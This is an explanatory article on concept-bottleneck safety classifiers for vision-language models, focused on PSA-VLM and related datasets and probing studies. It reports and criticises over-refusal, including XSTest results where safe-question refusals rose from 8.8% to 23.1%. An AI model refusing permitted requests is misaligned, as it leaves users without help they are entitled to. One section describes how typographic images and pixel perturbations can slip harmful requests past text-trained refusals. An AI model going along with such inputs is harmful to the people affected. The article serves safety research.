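# Concept-bottleneck safety classifiers in vision-language models and their cost to general performance

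## Vision-language models, safety classifiers and concept bottlenecks

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text, so it can, for example, answer a question about a photograph. A safety classifier sorts the model's inputs by risk so that the system can decline harmful requests or temper its answers to them. An ordinary neural classifier maps an image directly to a decision without giving reasons. A concept-bottleneck classifier first identifies properties that a person can name and check, such as the type and severity of the risk an image shows, and derives its decision from them.

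*PSA-VLM* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to a VLM. The system, also called PSA-VLM (for Progressive Safety Alignment), adds a few safety modules to LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. Both are old by the standards of late 2026, so the study's scores don't describe the VLMs now in use. The design question, whether a VLM can make its safety decisions through readable concepts and what it loses by doing so, is less dated.

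### How a VLM turns an image into text

LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) consists of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats it as the minimal template for VLMs built around a language model.

The encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. LLaVA-1.5 uses a version that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). CLIP divides each image into a 24-by-24 grid of squares 14 pixels wide and returns one vector for each square. The output is 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, as *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports.

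A language model cannot use these vectors directly. It represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector of a fixed width, which is 4,096 in the smaller version of Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5. A projector converts the image vectors to the same width. In the original LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix W, which turned the image features Z into projected vectors H = W·Z. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network. The model joins the projected vectors to the vectors of the user's question and generates its answer one token at a time. Each image adds 576 vectors to the input, none of which corresponds to a token in the model's vocabulary.

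Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Visual Instruction Tuning* how the original LLaVA acquired this ability in two rounds of training. In the round they call feature alignment, they froze the weights of the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. The model received an image with a request to describe it briefly, and training raised the probability of the original caption.

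The team then fine-tuned the model, which means they continued training it on a smaller and more specific set of examples. This training updated the projector and the whole language model but kept the encoder frozen. For the chatbot version, the team used 158,000 examples: 58,000 from conversations about an image, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that call for reasoning. GPT-4 wrote the answers from captions and the coordinates of objects in the images, without access to the images themselves.

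Updating every weight of a language model takes a lot of memory and can damage abilities the model already had. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses less memory. It keeps a weight matrix M fixed, adds the product of two thin matrices, B·A, and trains only B and A. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, M holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 256, the setting in PSA-VLM, B and A together hold about 2.1 million, an eighth as many.

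Full fine-tuning and LoRA are both common on LLaVA models. *SVIT* (2023) fine-tunes LLaVA either way. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) trains LLaVA-1.5's projector along with LoRA matrices on a frozen language model. To preserve general ability, it mixes its new examples with the 665,000 that LLaVA-1.5 was originally trained on. A developer who trains a VLM for safety also has to preserve its general ability.

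### Why an image can get past safety training on text

Developers have mostly used text to train language models to decline harmful requests. The PSA-VLM paper by Liu and colleagues starts from the claim that images can bypass this training. It cites earlier attack studies as support but does not measure how images do this, though LLaVA's design suggests a mechanism.

Safety training on text links refusals to patterns among word vectors. The language model receives an image as vectors from the projector, which were not part of that training. The projector was trained to produce vectors that the language model could use to write a caption, and this training rewards accurate descriptions of whatever the picture shows. LLaVA's fine-tuning examples also reward full answers, and neither training stage teaches the model that some pictures call for a refusal.

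An attacker can write a forbidden request inside a picture and type only "fill in the list shown here". The typed text is harmless, and the request reaches the language model in a form that its refusal training may not cover. In other cases only the picture is harmful, as when a pornographic photograph comes with the question "what is happening here?" An attacker can also change pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, in a pattern computed to steer the output. This account is inferred from how the parts of the model fit together, and how much each route contributes in a given model has to be measured.

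### A separate classifier or built-in modules

The simplest remedy is to put a separate classifier in front of the VLM. It examines the image, perhaps together with the question, and blocks the input if the estimated risk is too high. Because the VLM is unchanged, an operator can replace the classifier without retraining anything else, and ordinary performance suffers only when the classifier blocks a harmless input. But the arrangement is coarse, because the VLM receives no information about what the classifier found in the images it allows, unless the operator builds a way to pass it on.

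Safety modules inside the VLM work on image features that the encoder has already computed. Their output can shape the answer as well as permit or forbid it. For example, the model might describe a violent news photograph soberly but decline to help imitate what it shows. The modules add little computation compared with generating text, and Liu and colleagues call the addition negligible for PSA-VLM. However, built-in modules give the language model new inputs, and developers often retrain the language model to use them. Either change can alter answers about harmless images, so tests of a built-in defence should measure performance on ordinary tasks as well as false alarms.

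The classifier's location does not by itself make either arrangement explainable. A built-in module can be as opaque as the rest of the network. Using readable concepts is a separate design choice, and the theory behind it comes from work on classifiers much simpler than a VLM.

### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the design its standard form. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a function g predicts a list of concepts c from an input x, such as the pixels of an image, and a function f predicts the label y from those concepts. The full prediction is f(g(x)), so the input affects it only through the concepts.

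One test case for concept bottleneck models was grading knee x-rays for arthritis. The model predicted ten clinical properties, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and computed the grade from those ten values. Another model identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The training examples needed concept labels as well as the final label, which is expensive, but the trained model takes only the image as input.

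A CBM predicts the label only from the concepts, so a person can overwrite a concept and the model will recompute the label from the new value. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. It would not work in a network that predicts concepts and a label side by side from the same internal features. That network's concept outputs may be accurate, but changing one does not affect the label. An intervention changes a value inside the model and does not show cause and effect in the world. For example, deleting "bone spur" from the list shows how the model would grade the x-ray without one, but not how removing the spur would affect the patient's knee.

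They compare three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits g to predict the true concepts from images and, separately, fits f to predict the label from the true concepts. In use, f then receives predicted concepts, with errors of a kind it never met in training. Sequential training fits g in the same way but trains f on g's predictions, so that f can adapt to g's habitual mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising a single loss over all training examples i and concepts j:

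$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

Here L_Y measures the error in the label, L_C measures the error in each concept, and the weight λ sets how much concept errors count. Joint training approaches ordinary end-to-end training as λ approaches zero, and sequential training as λ grows without limit. Koh and colleagues searched for the λ that gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, and chose 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

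Joint training lets errors in predicting the label reshape the concepts. This can improve label predictions, but a score named "bone spur" may then carry other information that helps predict the label, a fault researchers call leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) disputes Koh and colleagues' preference for joint training and argues that independent training may be the only regime that delivers what a CBM is meant to provide. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, finds all three regimes in use and none dominant.

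Researchers were using bottlenecks made of human-chosen attributes to identify faces and animals by 2009, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate. Most of the literature is much more recent. Of the papers in the same survey by Knab and colleagues, two date from 2020, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% work on images alone, and nearly all do classification rather than generation. PSA-VLM therefore combines a well-studied task, classifying an image through concepts, with a much less studied one, using the result to control free-text output.

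### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a cook photographs a kitchen counter with a large knife and a lot of spilled tomato sauce. The function g gives the picture three concept scores between 0 and 1: 0.7 for "weapon", 0.8 for "injury" and 0.1 for "threat to a person". The function f, a linear rule, multiplies each score by a fixed weight, adds the results and returns "unsafe" if the total exceeds 1.5.

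| Concept | Predicted score | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Injury | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Threat to a person | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Verdict | | | unsafe | safe |

The total is 2.5, so the verdict is "unsafe". A reviewer sees that "injury" contributes 1.6, looks at the picture and finds that the model mistook sauce for blood. She sets the "injury" score to 0. The total falls to 0.9 and the verdict becomes "safe", with no retraining. If she had set the weapon score to 0 instead, the total would have been 1.8 and the verdict would still have been "unsafe". Knab and colleagues illustrate the same operation with a model that mistakes a living room for a bedroom because it wrongly detects a bed. A user changes the "bed" score from 0.8 to 0, and the label changes.

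An operator can also change the rule without changing the scores. A hospital that expects pictures of wounds might set the weight of "injury" to zero for every image, and the other two concepts would work as before. All of this depends on the scores measuring what their names suggest. If, through leakage, the "injury" score also carried general information about how alarming a picture looks, setting it to zero would remove more than intended.

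### The claims to be tested

Liu and colleagues claim that aligning a VLM's predictions with safety concepts makes its defence more explainable and controllable while "minimally impacting general performance". Each claim has a fairly definite meaning in the kitchen example.

The defence is explainable if a person can learn why the model declined by reading the predicted type and level of risk. The predictions must be accurate and the model's answer must depend on them, because even a correct label doesn't explain an answer that the model produced for other reasons. The defence is controllable if changing a concept, or the rule attached to it, changes the answer in the intended way without changing unrelated answers. The claim about general performance concerns ordinary questions on ordinary images, and the study tests it on three public benchmarks, MMBench, SEED-Bench and MME.

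These aims conflict more in a VLM than in an x-ray grader. Ten clinical properties can capture nearly everything an arthritis grade depends on, but PSA-VLM's explicit outputs are six types of risk and three levels, which can't represent ordinary details such as the colour of a bus. If every answer had to pass through the safety concepts alone, the model would be useless for most questions about images. Ordinary image features must therefore reach the language model by a separate route, which Koh and colleagues would call a side channel. With that route open, the definition no longer guarantees that the answer depends on the concepts, so for PSA-VLM this dependence has to be shown by experiment.

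## What counts as a safety concept

A concept bottleneck makes a decision easier to understand only if the concepts are informative. Image safety researchers use "concept" for three things. Observable content is something a person can point to in the picture, such as a weapon, a swastika or a naked body. A policy category is a heading in a set of rules, such as illegal risk or privacy. A verdict is a judgement of how serious the problem is, such as "high risk" or "unsafe".

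In a photograph of a man threatening a cashier with a gun, the man, the gun and the direction he points it are content, "violence" is a category, and "high risk" is a verdict. People who disagree about what a website should allow can still agree that the photograph shows a gun. To agree on the category, they need to share the same rules, and to agree on the verdict, they also need to share a standard of severity.

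Liu and colleagues use "concept" even more loosely. They describe PSA-VLM's safety tokens, which are trainable vectors placed beside the image features, as an implicit concept that people cannot interpret. People can't check such a vector against a picture as they can check the x-ray model's "bone spur" against an x-ray.

### Why PSA-VLM's types and levels explain less than content would

PSA-VLM's readable outputs are a type and a level. Liu and colleagues list six types: politics, illegal risk, insults and bullying, fairness, privacy and misleading content. All six are policy categories. No visible object amounts to "fairness", and a portrait may become a privacy risk only when someone asks the model who the person is. Elsewhere in the paper, they give pornography, which isn't on the list, as an example of a type. It is closer to observable content than any of the six.

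The levels (high, medium and low) are judgments, and Liu and colleagues used different grading rules for each category. "Medium" under politics and "medium" under privacy may therefore not be equally serious.

In the kitchen example, the reviewer could correct the model because it had given a score for "injury" and she could see that the red on the counter was sauce. If the model had predicted "illegal risk, high", she would have known which rule it applied but not what in the picture led to that prediction, so she would have had to judge the whole image again to check it. A verdict of "high risk" would help her even less. A model that predicts "high risk" and then declines because the risk is high is like an x-ray model that predicts the arthritis grade and then derives the grade from that prediction.

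Interventions differ in the same way. Setting "injury" to zero corrects one perceptual error and leaves the rest of the rule unchanged, whereas changing "high" to "low" overrides the model's conclusion.

The usual defence of categories is that moderators act on them. Users want to know which rule a removed picture broke, and websites assign reviewers and count removals by rule. Akyon and Temizel (2026), in *SenBen*, note that moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google cover between 4 and 11 categories with severity scores, and don't show where in the image the problem lies. PSA-VLM's outputs have much the same form. Content also can't settle every case, since a knife is ordinary in a kitchen and deception has no characteristic object.

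This defence shows that a moderation system needs categories, but not that they are enough. Someone who doubts the model's interpretation of a picture also needs to know what content the model detected in it. A bottleneck could provide both by predicting the content first and then deriving the category from it with an explicit rule. PSA-VLM has no content step, so a reader can learn which policy category the model chose for an image but not why.

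### How other researchers chose their vocabularies

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) built *UnsafeBench* from 11 categories in OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking, illegal activity, deception, political, health and spam. To find images for each category, they split the policy's definitions into phrases and had a language model suggest more specific examples, such as "Confederate flag" for hate. After three annotators checked the suggestions, the team had 158 search terms.

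They used these terms to collect 12,932 images from LAION-5B, a collection of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated ones. Two annotators judged each image, and a third judged those on which they disagreed. The team labelled 4,048 images unsafe and 6,098 safe, and set aside 2,786 that were too unclear to judge. About 60% of the usable images were safe, although the search terms had been chosen to find unsafe ones. Irrelevant search results account for part of this, but it is also a reason not to judge an image unsafe just because it matches a search term. Even with written definitions, agreement was good but imperfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.697, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

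*Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts* (Qu, Backes and Zhang, 2025) gives a longer and more specific list. Its UnsafeConcepts dataset has 75 concepts and about 1,500 images, which were annotated manually, according to the paper's repository. The concepts range from "swastika", a visible symbol, to "sexual harassment", which an annotator can recognise only by interpreting people's behaviour.

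The team tested eight VLMs separately on recognising a concept and on judging whether it is unsafe. Most of the models recognised the concepts accurately but sometimes classified unsafe ones as safe. The open-source models also distinguished unsafe concepts differently in pictures and in text. Because a model can recognise a concept correctly and still misjudge its safety, a reviewer who is given only a category or a level can't tell whether to improve the model's recognition or its rules.

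SenBen has the most detailed content vocabulary of the datasets compared here. Akyon and Temizel describe each image with a scene graph of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For example, a graph might use the relation "hitting" to connect a man with the attribute "aggression" to a woman with the attribute "distress". The vocabulary has 25 object classes, 28 attributes and 14 relations, along with 16 tags for sensitive material such as gore and illegal drugs.

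The 13,999 images are frames from 157 films, about half of them sensitive. Google's Gemini 3 Pro drafted the labels and one of the two researchers corrected them, for less than $250 in total. Nobody measured whether a second person would have made the same corrections.

| Vocabulary | Labels | Kind of concept | Labelled material | Who labelled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA-VLM | 6 types, 3 levels | Category and verdict | About 11,000 pairs of risky images and queries | The researchers, by hand |
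| UnsafeBench | 11 categories, safe or unsafe | Category and verdict | 10,146 images | Three of the researchers |
| UnsafeConcepts | 75 concepts | Content, some of it open to interpretation | About 1,500 images | Human annotators |
| SenBen | 25 objects, 28 attributes, 14 relations, 16 tags | Content, with tags closer to categories | 13,999 film frames | Gemini 3 Pro, corrected by one researcher |

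Akyon and Temizel argue that scene graphs separate detection from policy. Two websites could apply different rules to the same graph without retraining the model. This is the strongest practical argument for content concepts such as "hitting", because they stay as accurate as before when a policy changes, while category labels become obsolete.

In the model they trained, however, one part writes the scene graph and a separate classifier predicts the tags directly from the image features. Deleting "hitting" from the graph would therefore leave the "violence" tag unchanged. Koh and colleagues' definition excludes this side-by-side arrangement.

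The separate classifier was more accurate, raising the average F1 for tags from 0.516 to 0.594. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The graph was weakest at relations, which often distinguish a person cooking with a knife from one attacking someone. The model found 24% of the relations, compared with 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had an advantage because it had drafted the labels.

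Among general VLMs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.658 on tags but drew a box in roughly the right place around only 8% of the sensitive objects. The Claude models have no built-in way of drawing boxes, so the low figure doesn't prove that the model missed the objects. But a model can evidently be fairly good at naming the category without being able to locate the evidence in the image.

Results for one vocabulary of safety concepts are also hard to apply to another, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which concepts it covers. Qu and colleagues found that the five conventional classifiers in UnsafeBench covered between one and nine of its 11 categories. *Safe-CLIP* (2023), a project to remove explicit material from CLIP, had to map its 20 concepts onto seven broader categories to compare them with those of an earlier dataset.

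### A nude in a painting and a swastika in a history lesson

A painted nude and a pornographic photograph can share the label "nudity". A museum's website would allow the painting, while a service for young children might not. SenBen has a separate tag for nudity in art, which appears on 199 frames, so an operator can permit that tag and still block other tags. PSA-VLM's types and levels have no equivalent, so an annotator could express the difference only by giving the painting a lower level or treating it as harmless.

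Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in art. For UnsafeBench, they judged an image by its content and intention, regardless of style. They then tested whether style affected three classifiers trained only on real-world images. They took realistic sexual and violent images that these classifiers had identified correctly and used an image generator to produce versions "in the style of oil painting" at six strengths. They also arranged images in grids, a common layout in AI-generated pictures. They removed versions whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and 153 variations. The classifiers generally became less accurate as the style grew stronger or the grid larger.

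The test used only 17 originals, so it can't give precise rates, but it shows why a safety label alone is ambiguous. If a classifier labels a painted nude "safe", it may be applying a tolerant policy towards art, or it may have failed to recognise the nudity. Separate outputs for "nudity" and "painting" would distinguish the two cases.

A swastika on a classroom poster is hard to classify because the symbol may look identical on a recruitment poster. DALL·E's policy includes "hateful symbols" in its definition of hate, and UnsafeConcepts lists the swastika as an unsafe concept. A history teacher could accept both labels and still object to a model that refuses to discuss the symbol.

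The classifiers tested in UnsafeBench flagged safe images as hateful and missed hateful ones. OpenAI's GPT-4V, an early VLM, flagged 42.5% of the safe images and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones. Q16, a smaller classifier built on CLIP, flagged 16.6% and missed 30.6%. Both models missed the same 58 hateful images, including some of tattooed swastikas. The safe images included harmless images of every kind, so the rates at which they were flagged don't show how often either model would block images used in a history lesson.

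One remedy is to let the operator write the policy. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA to read the list of forbidden categories from its prompt. For some unsafe training images, they listed only categories that the image did not violate and made "safe" the correct answer. This trained the model to judge images by the policy it receives. An operator could use it to switch off "hate" for a history archive, but that would also let through modern propaganda. Permitting the symbol only in lessons requires a concept for the picture's purpose. A caption or museum label sometimes shows that purpose, but often the only evidence is the user's question.

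### A harmless photograph and a dangerous question

Sometimes an image and a question are each harmless alone but dangerous together. A photograph of an electrical socket is harmless, and so is a question about plugging something in, but the combination is dangerous if the user asks about plugging in a finger. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (Wang, Ye et al., 2025) introduced an early benchmark of such cases, and researchers have since looked for the point inside a VLM where the judgement about the combination arises.

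*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset for this purpose, SSU-Bench, in which each pair has two image-question combinations. In 57 pairs, the image stays the same and one item in the question changes, such as standing "behind" a railing or "beyond" it. In another 60, the question stays the same and the image changes, as when the user asks whether some food is suitable for a person with a peanut allergy. Two annotators had to agree that every image and question was harmless alone and that exactly one combination in each pair was unsafe.

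The team asked three VLMs to classify each combination as safe or unsafe. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B each judged both halves correctly in 25 of the 60 image pairs, and InternVL3-8B did so in 15. For the pairs a model got right, the researchers used activation patching: they copied internal vectors from the safe run into the unsafe run at one layer and measured how far the verdict moved. They called the result recovery:

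$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}{P_{\text{safe}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

Each P is the probability the model assigns to the answer "safe". If P is 0.9 in the safe run, 0.1 in the unsafe run and 0.5 after patching, recovery is 0.5.

In all three models, patching the changed part of the image or question shifted the verdict in the earlier layers and then lost its effect, while patching the last token of the input had almost no effect until later layers. For image pairs, average recovery at the last token first passed 0.5 at layer 44 of 64 in Qwen, 18 of 28 in InternVL3 and 26 of 48 in Gemma, counting from zero. In Gemma, recovery jumped from 0.394 to 0.903 in a single layer. The joint verdict therefore becomes available at the end of the input more than halfway through the language model, long after the image encoder has finished.

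The researchers could also read the verdict from the last token's vector with a simple linear score. They measured how well this worked with AUC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen safe case above an unsafe one, where 0.5 is guessing. At the layers where patching took effect, AUC was between 0.94 and 0.995 for the model's own verdict. For the correct labels of the image pairs, it levelled off between 0.75 and 0.82, so a verdict that can be read from the vector may still be wrong.

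The experiment has limits. Patching shows that a vector can influence the verdict, but not that the vector is necessary for it. In 46 of the 60 image pairs, the editing software also altered pixels outside the intended region. The models were also asked for a safety verdict, and they may not form one in the same way when they are only answering a user.

In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied models that had not been asked for a verdict. They first examined five public benchmarks meant to test safety in context and found that images alone could predict the labels in every one. In one, MMSafeAware, simple colour statistics separated safe from unsafe cases perfectly. Pairing harmless and harmful questions with identical photographs removed this shortcut but created another, because the question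 could predict the label with almost no help from the photograph. A classifier given the question and a blank grey image reached an AUC of 0.9645.

They therefore built a test that neither shortcut could solve. Each of its 600 groups crosses a safe and a hazardous scene with two requests, one to act and one to describe. Their example of a dish of food shows the pattern:

| Scene | "How should I serve this?" | "Describe this dish." |
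|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Safe | Safe |
| Spoiled food | Unsafe | Safe |

A rule that sees only the image gives the two spoiled-food cases the same score, and a rule that sees only the request can't separate fresh from spoiled food. Neither can rank the unsafe case first in more than half of the groups. Zhang and colleagues trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on the internal vectors of two VLMs. At an intermediate layer, the probes ranked the unsafe case first in the following shares of groups:

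| What the probe received | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 0.468 | 0.433 |
| Request alone | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| Image and request processed separately, then joined | 0.930 | 0.859 |
| Image and request processed together | 0.958 | 0.930 |

Most of the information was available even when the model had processed the image and the request separately. This is possible because the separate scores can be added. If a hazardous scene scores 1 and a request to act scores 1, only the unsafe combination totals 2, so a threshold of 1.5 identifies it. A linear rule like the one in the kitchen example could therefore handle these cases if it had a concept for the request as well as concepts for the image.

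Concepts computed from the image alone can't reflect what the user asks. In the VLMs that Zhang and colleagues tested, the image comes before the question, and each position can use only what comes before it. When they changed the question, the vectors at the image positions stayed the same in every layer. A monitor that reads only those vectors must either flag spoiled food whatever the user asks, which leads to over-refusal, or miss a request to serve it.

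PSA-VLM has a related problem in its labels. Its classifier of type and level receives both the question and the image features, so it could in principle use both. But Liu and colleagues assigned the types and levels to images, so a picture has the same correct label whatever the user asks. Training on these labels therefore does not teach the classifier to distinguish serving a dish from describing it.

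Better training data may help. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that most safety datasets teach a model how to respond but little about how the image should affect its judgement. They trained three kinds of VLM on contrasting examples and report better recognition of joint risks and a better balance between safety and over-refusal.

Training on such examples doesn't by itself produce readable concepts, and a short list of concepts may never cover every case. Zhang and colleagues' test only requires distinguishing acting from describing, and its descriptive requests came from just eight templates. Their probes also transferred badly between public benchmarks, with AUC falling to between 0.48 and 0.67. The railing question in SSU-Bench needs a concept as specific as "asks to stand on the far side of a barrier". Neither PSA-VLM's six types nor the 75 entries of UnsafeConcepts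 were designed to describe requests in that detail.

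## How PSA-VLM builds safety concepts into a vision-language model

PSA-VLM keeps LLaVA's path from image to answer and adds a second path that predicts the type and level of risk. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user submits a photograph of a man in a hard hat, black shirt and tie, and asks for a short résumé of his job and education. The model guesses that he is a construction worker or an engineer when the defence is off, but refuses on privacy grounds when it is on.

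### Two projections of the same image

The image encoder turns the photograph into a set of vectors, h_o. Two projectors then process these vectors separately:

$$\mathbf{h}_i = f_\phi(\mathbf{h}_o), \qquad \mathbf{h}_s = g_\phi(\mathbf{h}_o)$$

f_φ is LLaVA's original projector, and h_i is what LLaVA would normally pass to its language model. g_φ is the safety projector, and h_s is a second set of vectors meant to highlight risky content. Liu and colleagues added a projector instead of retraining the original one to keep the ordinary image features unchanged.

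The safety projector's design comes from Honeybee, a 2024 VLM. LLaVA's projector converts each of the 576 squares of an image separately, whereas Honeybee's combines neighbouring squares. This could help with a detail that spans a few squares, such as an identity card on a desk.

The team used t-SNE to plot the features of unsafe images in two dimensions before and after the safety projector. The images formed much clearer clusters by risk type and level after the projector, which the researchers take as a sign that the system identifies risks reliably. The plots suggest that the projector learned to separate the classes in its training labels, but they don't show what it responds to in a picture. This plotting method can also make groups look more distinct than they are.

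### The safety tokens

The system then places one set of safety tokens in front of h_i and another in front of h_s:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{comb}} = [\mathbf{s}_t^{(1)};\, \mathbf{h}_i], \qquad \mathbf{h}^s_{\text{comb}} = [\mathbf{s}_t^{(2)};\, \mathbf{h}_s]$$

The semicolon means the two parts form one longer sequence. Each set has 64 tokens of 4,096 numbers, so if h_i holds the usual 576 vectors, h_comb holds 640. Together, the two sets add about 524,000 trainable parameters to a model with roughly seven billion.

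The tokens have the same values for every input once training ends, so the same 64 vectors precede the image of the man in the hard hat and a pornographic photograph. By themselves they carry no information about either picture. They can only change how later layers process the image vectors, much as a fixed instruction at the start of a prompt would. Liu and colleagues write that the tokens categorise images as safe or unsafe, but the equation gives them only this more limited role. Their fixed values also distinguish them from a concept such as "bone spur", which takes a new value for each x-ray.

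The combined features go into the language model and include h_i, which preserves the side channel for ordinary image content. The paper is less clear about the safety features. Its prose could mean that both sequences enter the language model, but its training formula for that model includes only the original input and the safety tokens.

### The classifier of type and level

The safety head compares the user's text with the safety features through cross-attention, written CA:

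$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{attn}} = \text{CA}(\mathbf{h}_t,\, \mathbf{h}^s_{\text{comb}})$$

Here h_t holds one vector for each token of the text. The module computes a query from each text vector, and a key and a value from each safety vector. It compares each query with every key, converts the match scores into weights that add to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. Eight attention heads do this in parallel with different learned weights. In principle, the word "job" in the résumé request could give more weight to the part of the photograph that shows the hard hat.

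LLaVA has no native cross-attention, because it processes image and text vectors in a single sequence. The eight-head module described in the paper's supplement is therefore an addition, although Liu and colleagues describe this step as using the VLM's native cross-attention.

Two classifiers then turn the result into probabilities, one for the type of risk (t) and one for its level (l):

$$\mathbf{y}_j = \text{Softmax}(\mathbf{W}_j\, \mathbf{h}_{\text{attn}}), \qquad j \in \{t, l\}$$

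Each matrix W_j produces one score per class, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The supplement also lists a "clean" type and a level of 0 for harmless inputs, so the classifiers appear to choose among seven types and four levels.

Softmax makes the probabilities of all the types add up to 1, so a higher score for one type lowers the probabilities of the others. Suppose a picture scores 2 for privacy and 0 for the other six types, which gives privacy a probability of 0.55. If the picture also shows something illegal and scores 4 for that, the probability of privacy falls to 0.11, although the evidence for it hasn't changed. The kitchen classifier had a separate score for each concept, so "weapon" and "injury" could both be high. PSA-VLM has no equally direct way to report that a picture carries two kinds of risk.

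When PSA-VLM detects a risk, it influences the answer by adding a written instruction to the user's question. The wording of the instruction depends on the predicted type and level of risk.

| Part | Purpose | Can a person read its output? |
|---|---|---|
| Original projector | Passes ordinary image content to the language model | No |
| Safety projector | Extracts features that separate kinds of risk | No |
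| Safety tokens | Adjust how later layers process the image | No |
| Cross-attention | Combines the text with the safety features | No |
| Type and level classifiers | Name the risk and grade it | Yes |

If the classifiers do include the harmless classes, the readable output amounts to eleven probabilities.

### Whether the verdict depends on the question

Cross-attention returns one vector for each position in the text, but according to the supplement, the classifiers use only the first. LLaVA's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, normally begins every input with the same start token, and PSA-VLM keeps LLaVA's special tokens and system prompts. The first position may therefore hold the same token whatever the user asks.

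For a single attention head, the output at that position is

$$\mathbf{h}^{(1)}_{\text{attn}} = \sum_m a_m \mathbf{v}_m, \qquad a_m = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_1 \cdot \mathbf{k}_m / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_n \exp(\mathbf{q}_1 \cdot \mathbf{k}_n / \sqrt{d})}$$

The query q₁ comes from the first text token, the keys k and values v come from the safety features, and d is the width of the head. If the first token is always the same, q₁ is too, and only the image can change the result. The image of the man in the hard hat would then receive the same type and level whether the user asked for his résumé or for the colour of his shirt, and only the language model could distinguish the two requests.

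This is an inference from the published description, and the paper doesn't test it. It would be wrong if, for example, the text vectors exchanged information in both directions before reaching the safety head. Removing the start token would make little difference, because the verdict would then depend on whichever token came first. Taking the text vectors from inside the language model wouldn't help either, because its first position can't use information from later tokens.

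An earlier test of the same system on text gives partial evidence on this question. *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe questions used to test whether a model is too cautious. The original LLaVA-1.5 answered 91.2% of the safe questions and 26.5% of the unsafe ones. With the safety modules added and the language model unchanged, it answered 76.9% of the safe questions and 7.5% of the unsafe ones.

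Refusals of safe questions rose from 8.8% to 23.1%, although a classifier that classified questions accurately should have reduced mainly the unsafe answers. The rise is consistent with the modules making the model more cautious overall and leaving the language model to distinguish between questions. But a classifier that processes the questions and often misclassifies them could produce the same pattern.

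Anyone with the trained model could easily test this inference by keeping the image fixed, changing the question and comparing the eleven probabilities. If the inference is right, the probabilities won't change.

In that case, the classifier could not learn to distinguish serving spoiled food from describing it, even if every combination of image and question had its own label.

### The same system before it had a concept bottleneck

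The paper with the XSTest results dates from May 2024, six months before PSA-VLM, and calls the system SafeVLM. Its eight authors also wrote the PSA-VLM paper, with one additional co-author. SafeVLM has the same safety projector, tokens and head as PSA-VLM, with 64 tokens and eight attention heads in both. The two papers also report identical scores for the 7-billion-parameter model. On RTVLM, a safety benchmark on which GPT-4 rates answers from 0 to 10, the model scores 8.18 with the language model frozen and 8.26 after fine-tuning it.

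The SafeVLM paper never describes the system as a concept bottleneck or cites Koh and colleagues. It argues that the language model can already handle risky text, so it only needs information about risks in the image. The paper justifies the safety head on the practical grounds that users may want to know why the model rejected an input and that adults and children may need different rules.

The concept-bottleneck description is therefore a later interpretation of a finished system. It can still be accurate, since a design can meet a definition that its creators weren't thinking of. But the 7B scores can't count as evidence for the bottleneck idea in particular, because Liu and colleagues had already obtained and explained them without it.

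The PSA-VLM paper did add some new material:

- It reports results for a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, which scored 8.40 on RTVLM with the language model frozen and 8.46 after fine-tuning.
- It compares PSA-VLM with LLaVA models fine-tuned on VLGuard, a safety dataset, without any new modules.
- It gives examples in which the researchers switch off the defence for one type of risk.
- It applies the modules to MiniGPT-4, another open VLM, in three versions that scored between 7.56 and 8.05 on RTVLM.

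The MiniGPT-4 results show that the modules can work with a different architecture. Liu and colleagues also say that they made MiniGPT-4 safer, but their table gives no scores for MiniGPT-4 without the modules, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

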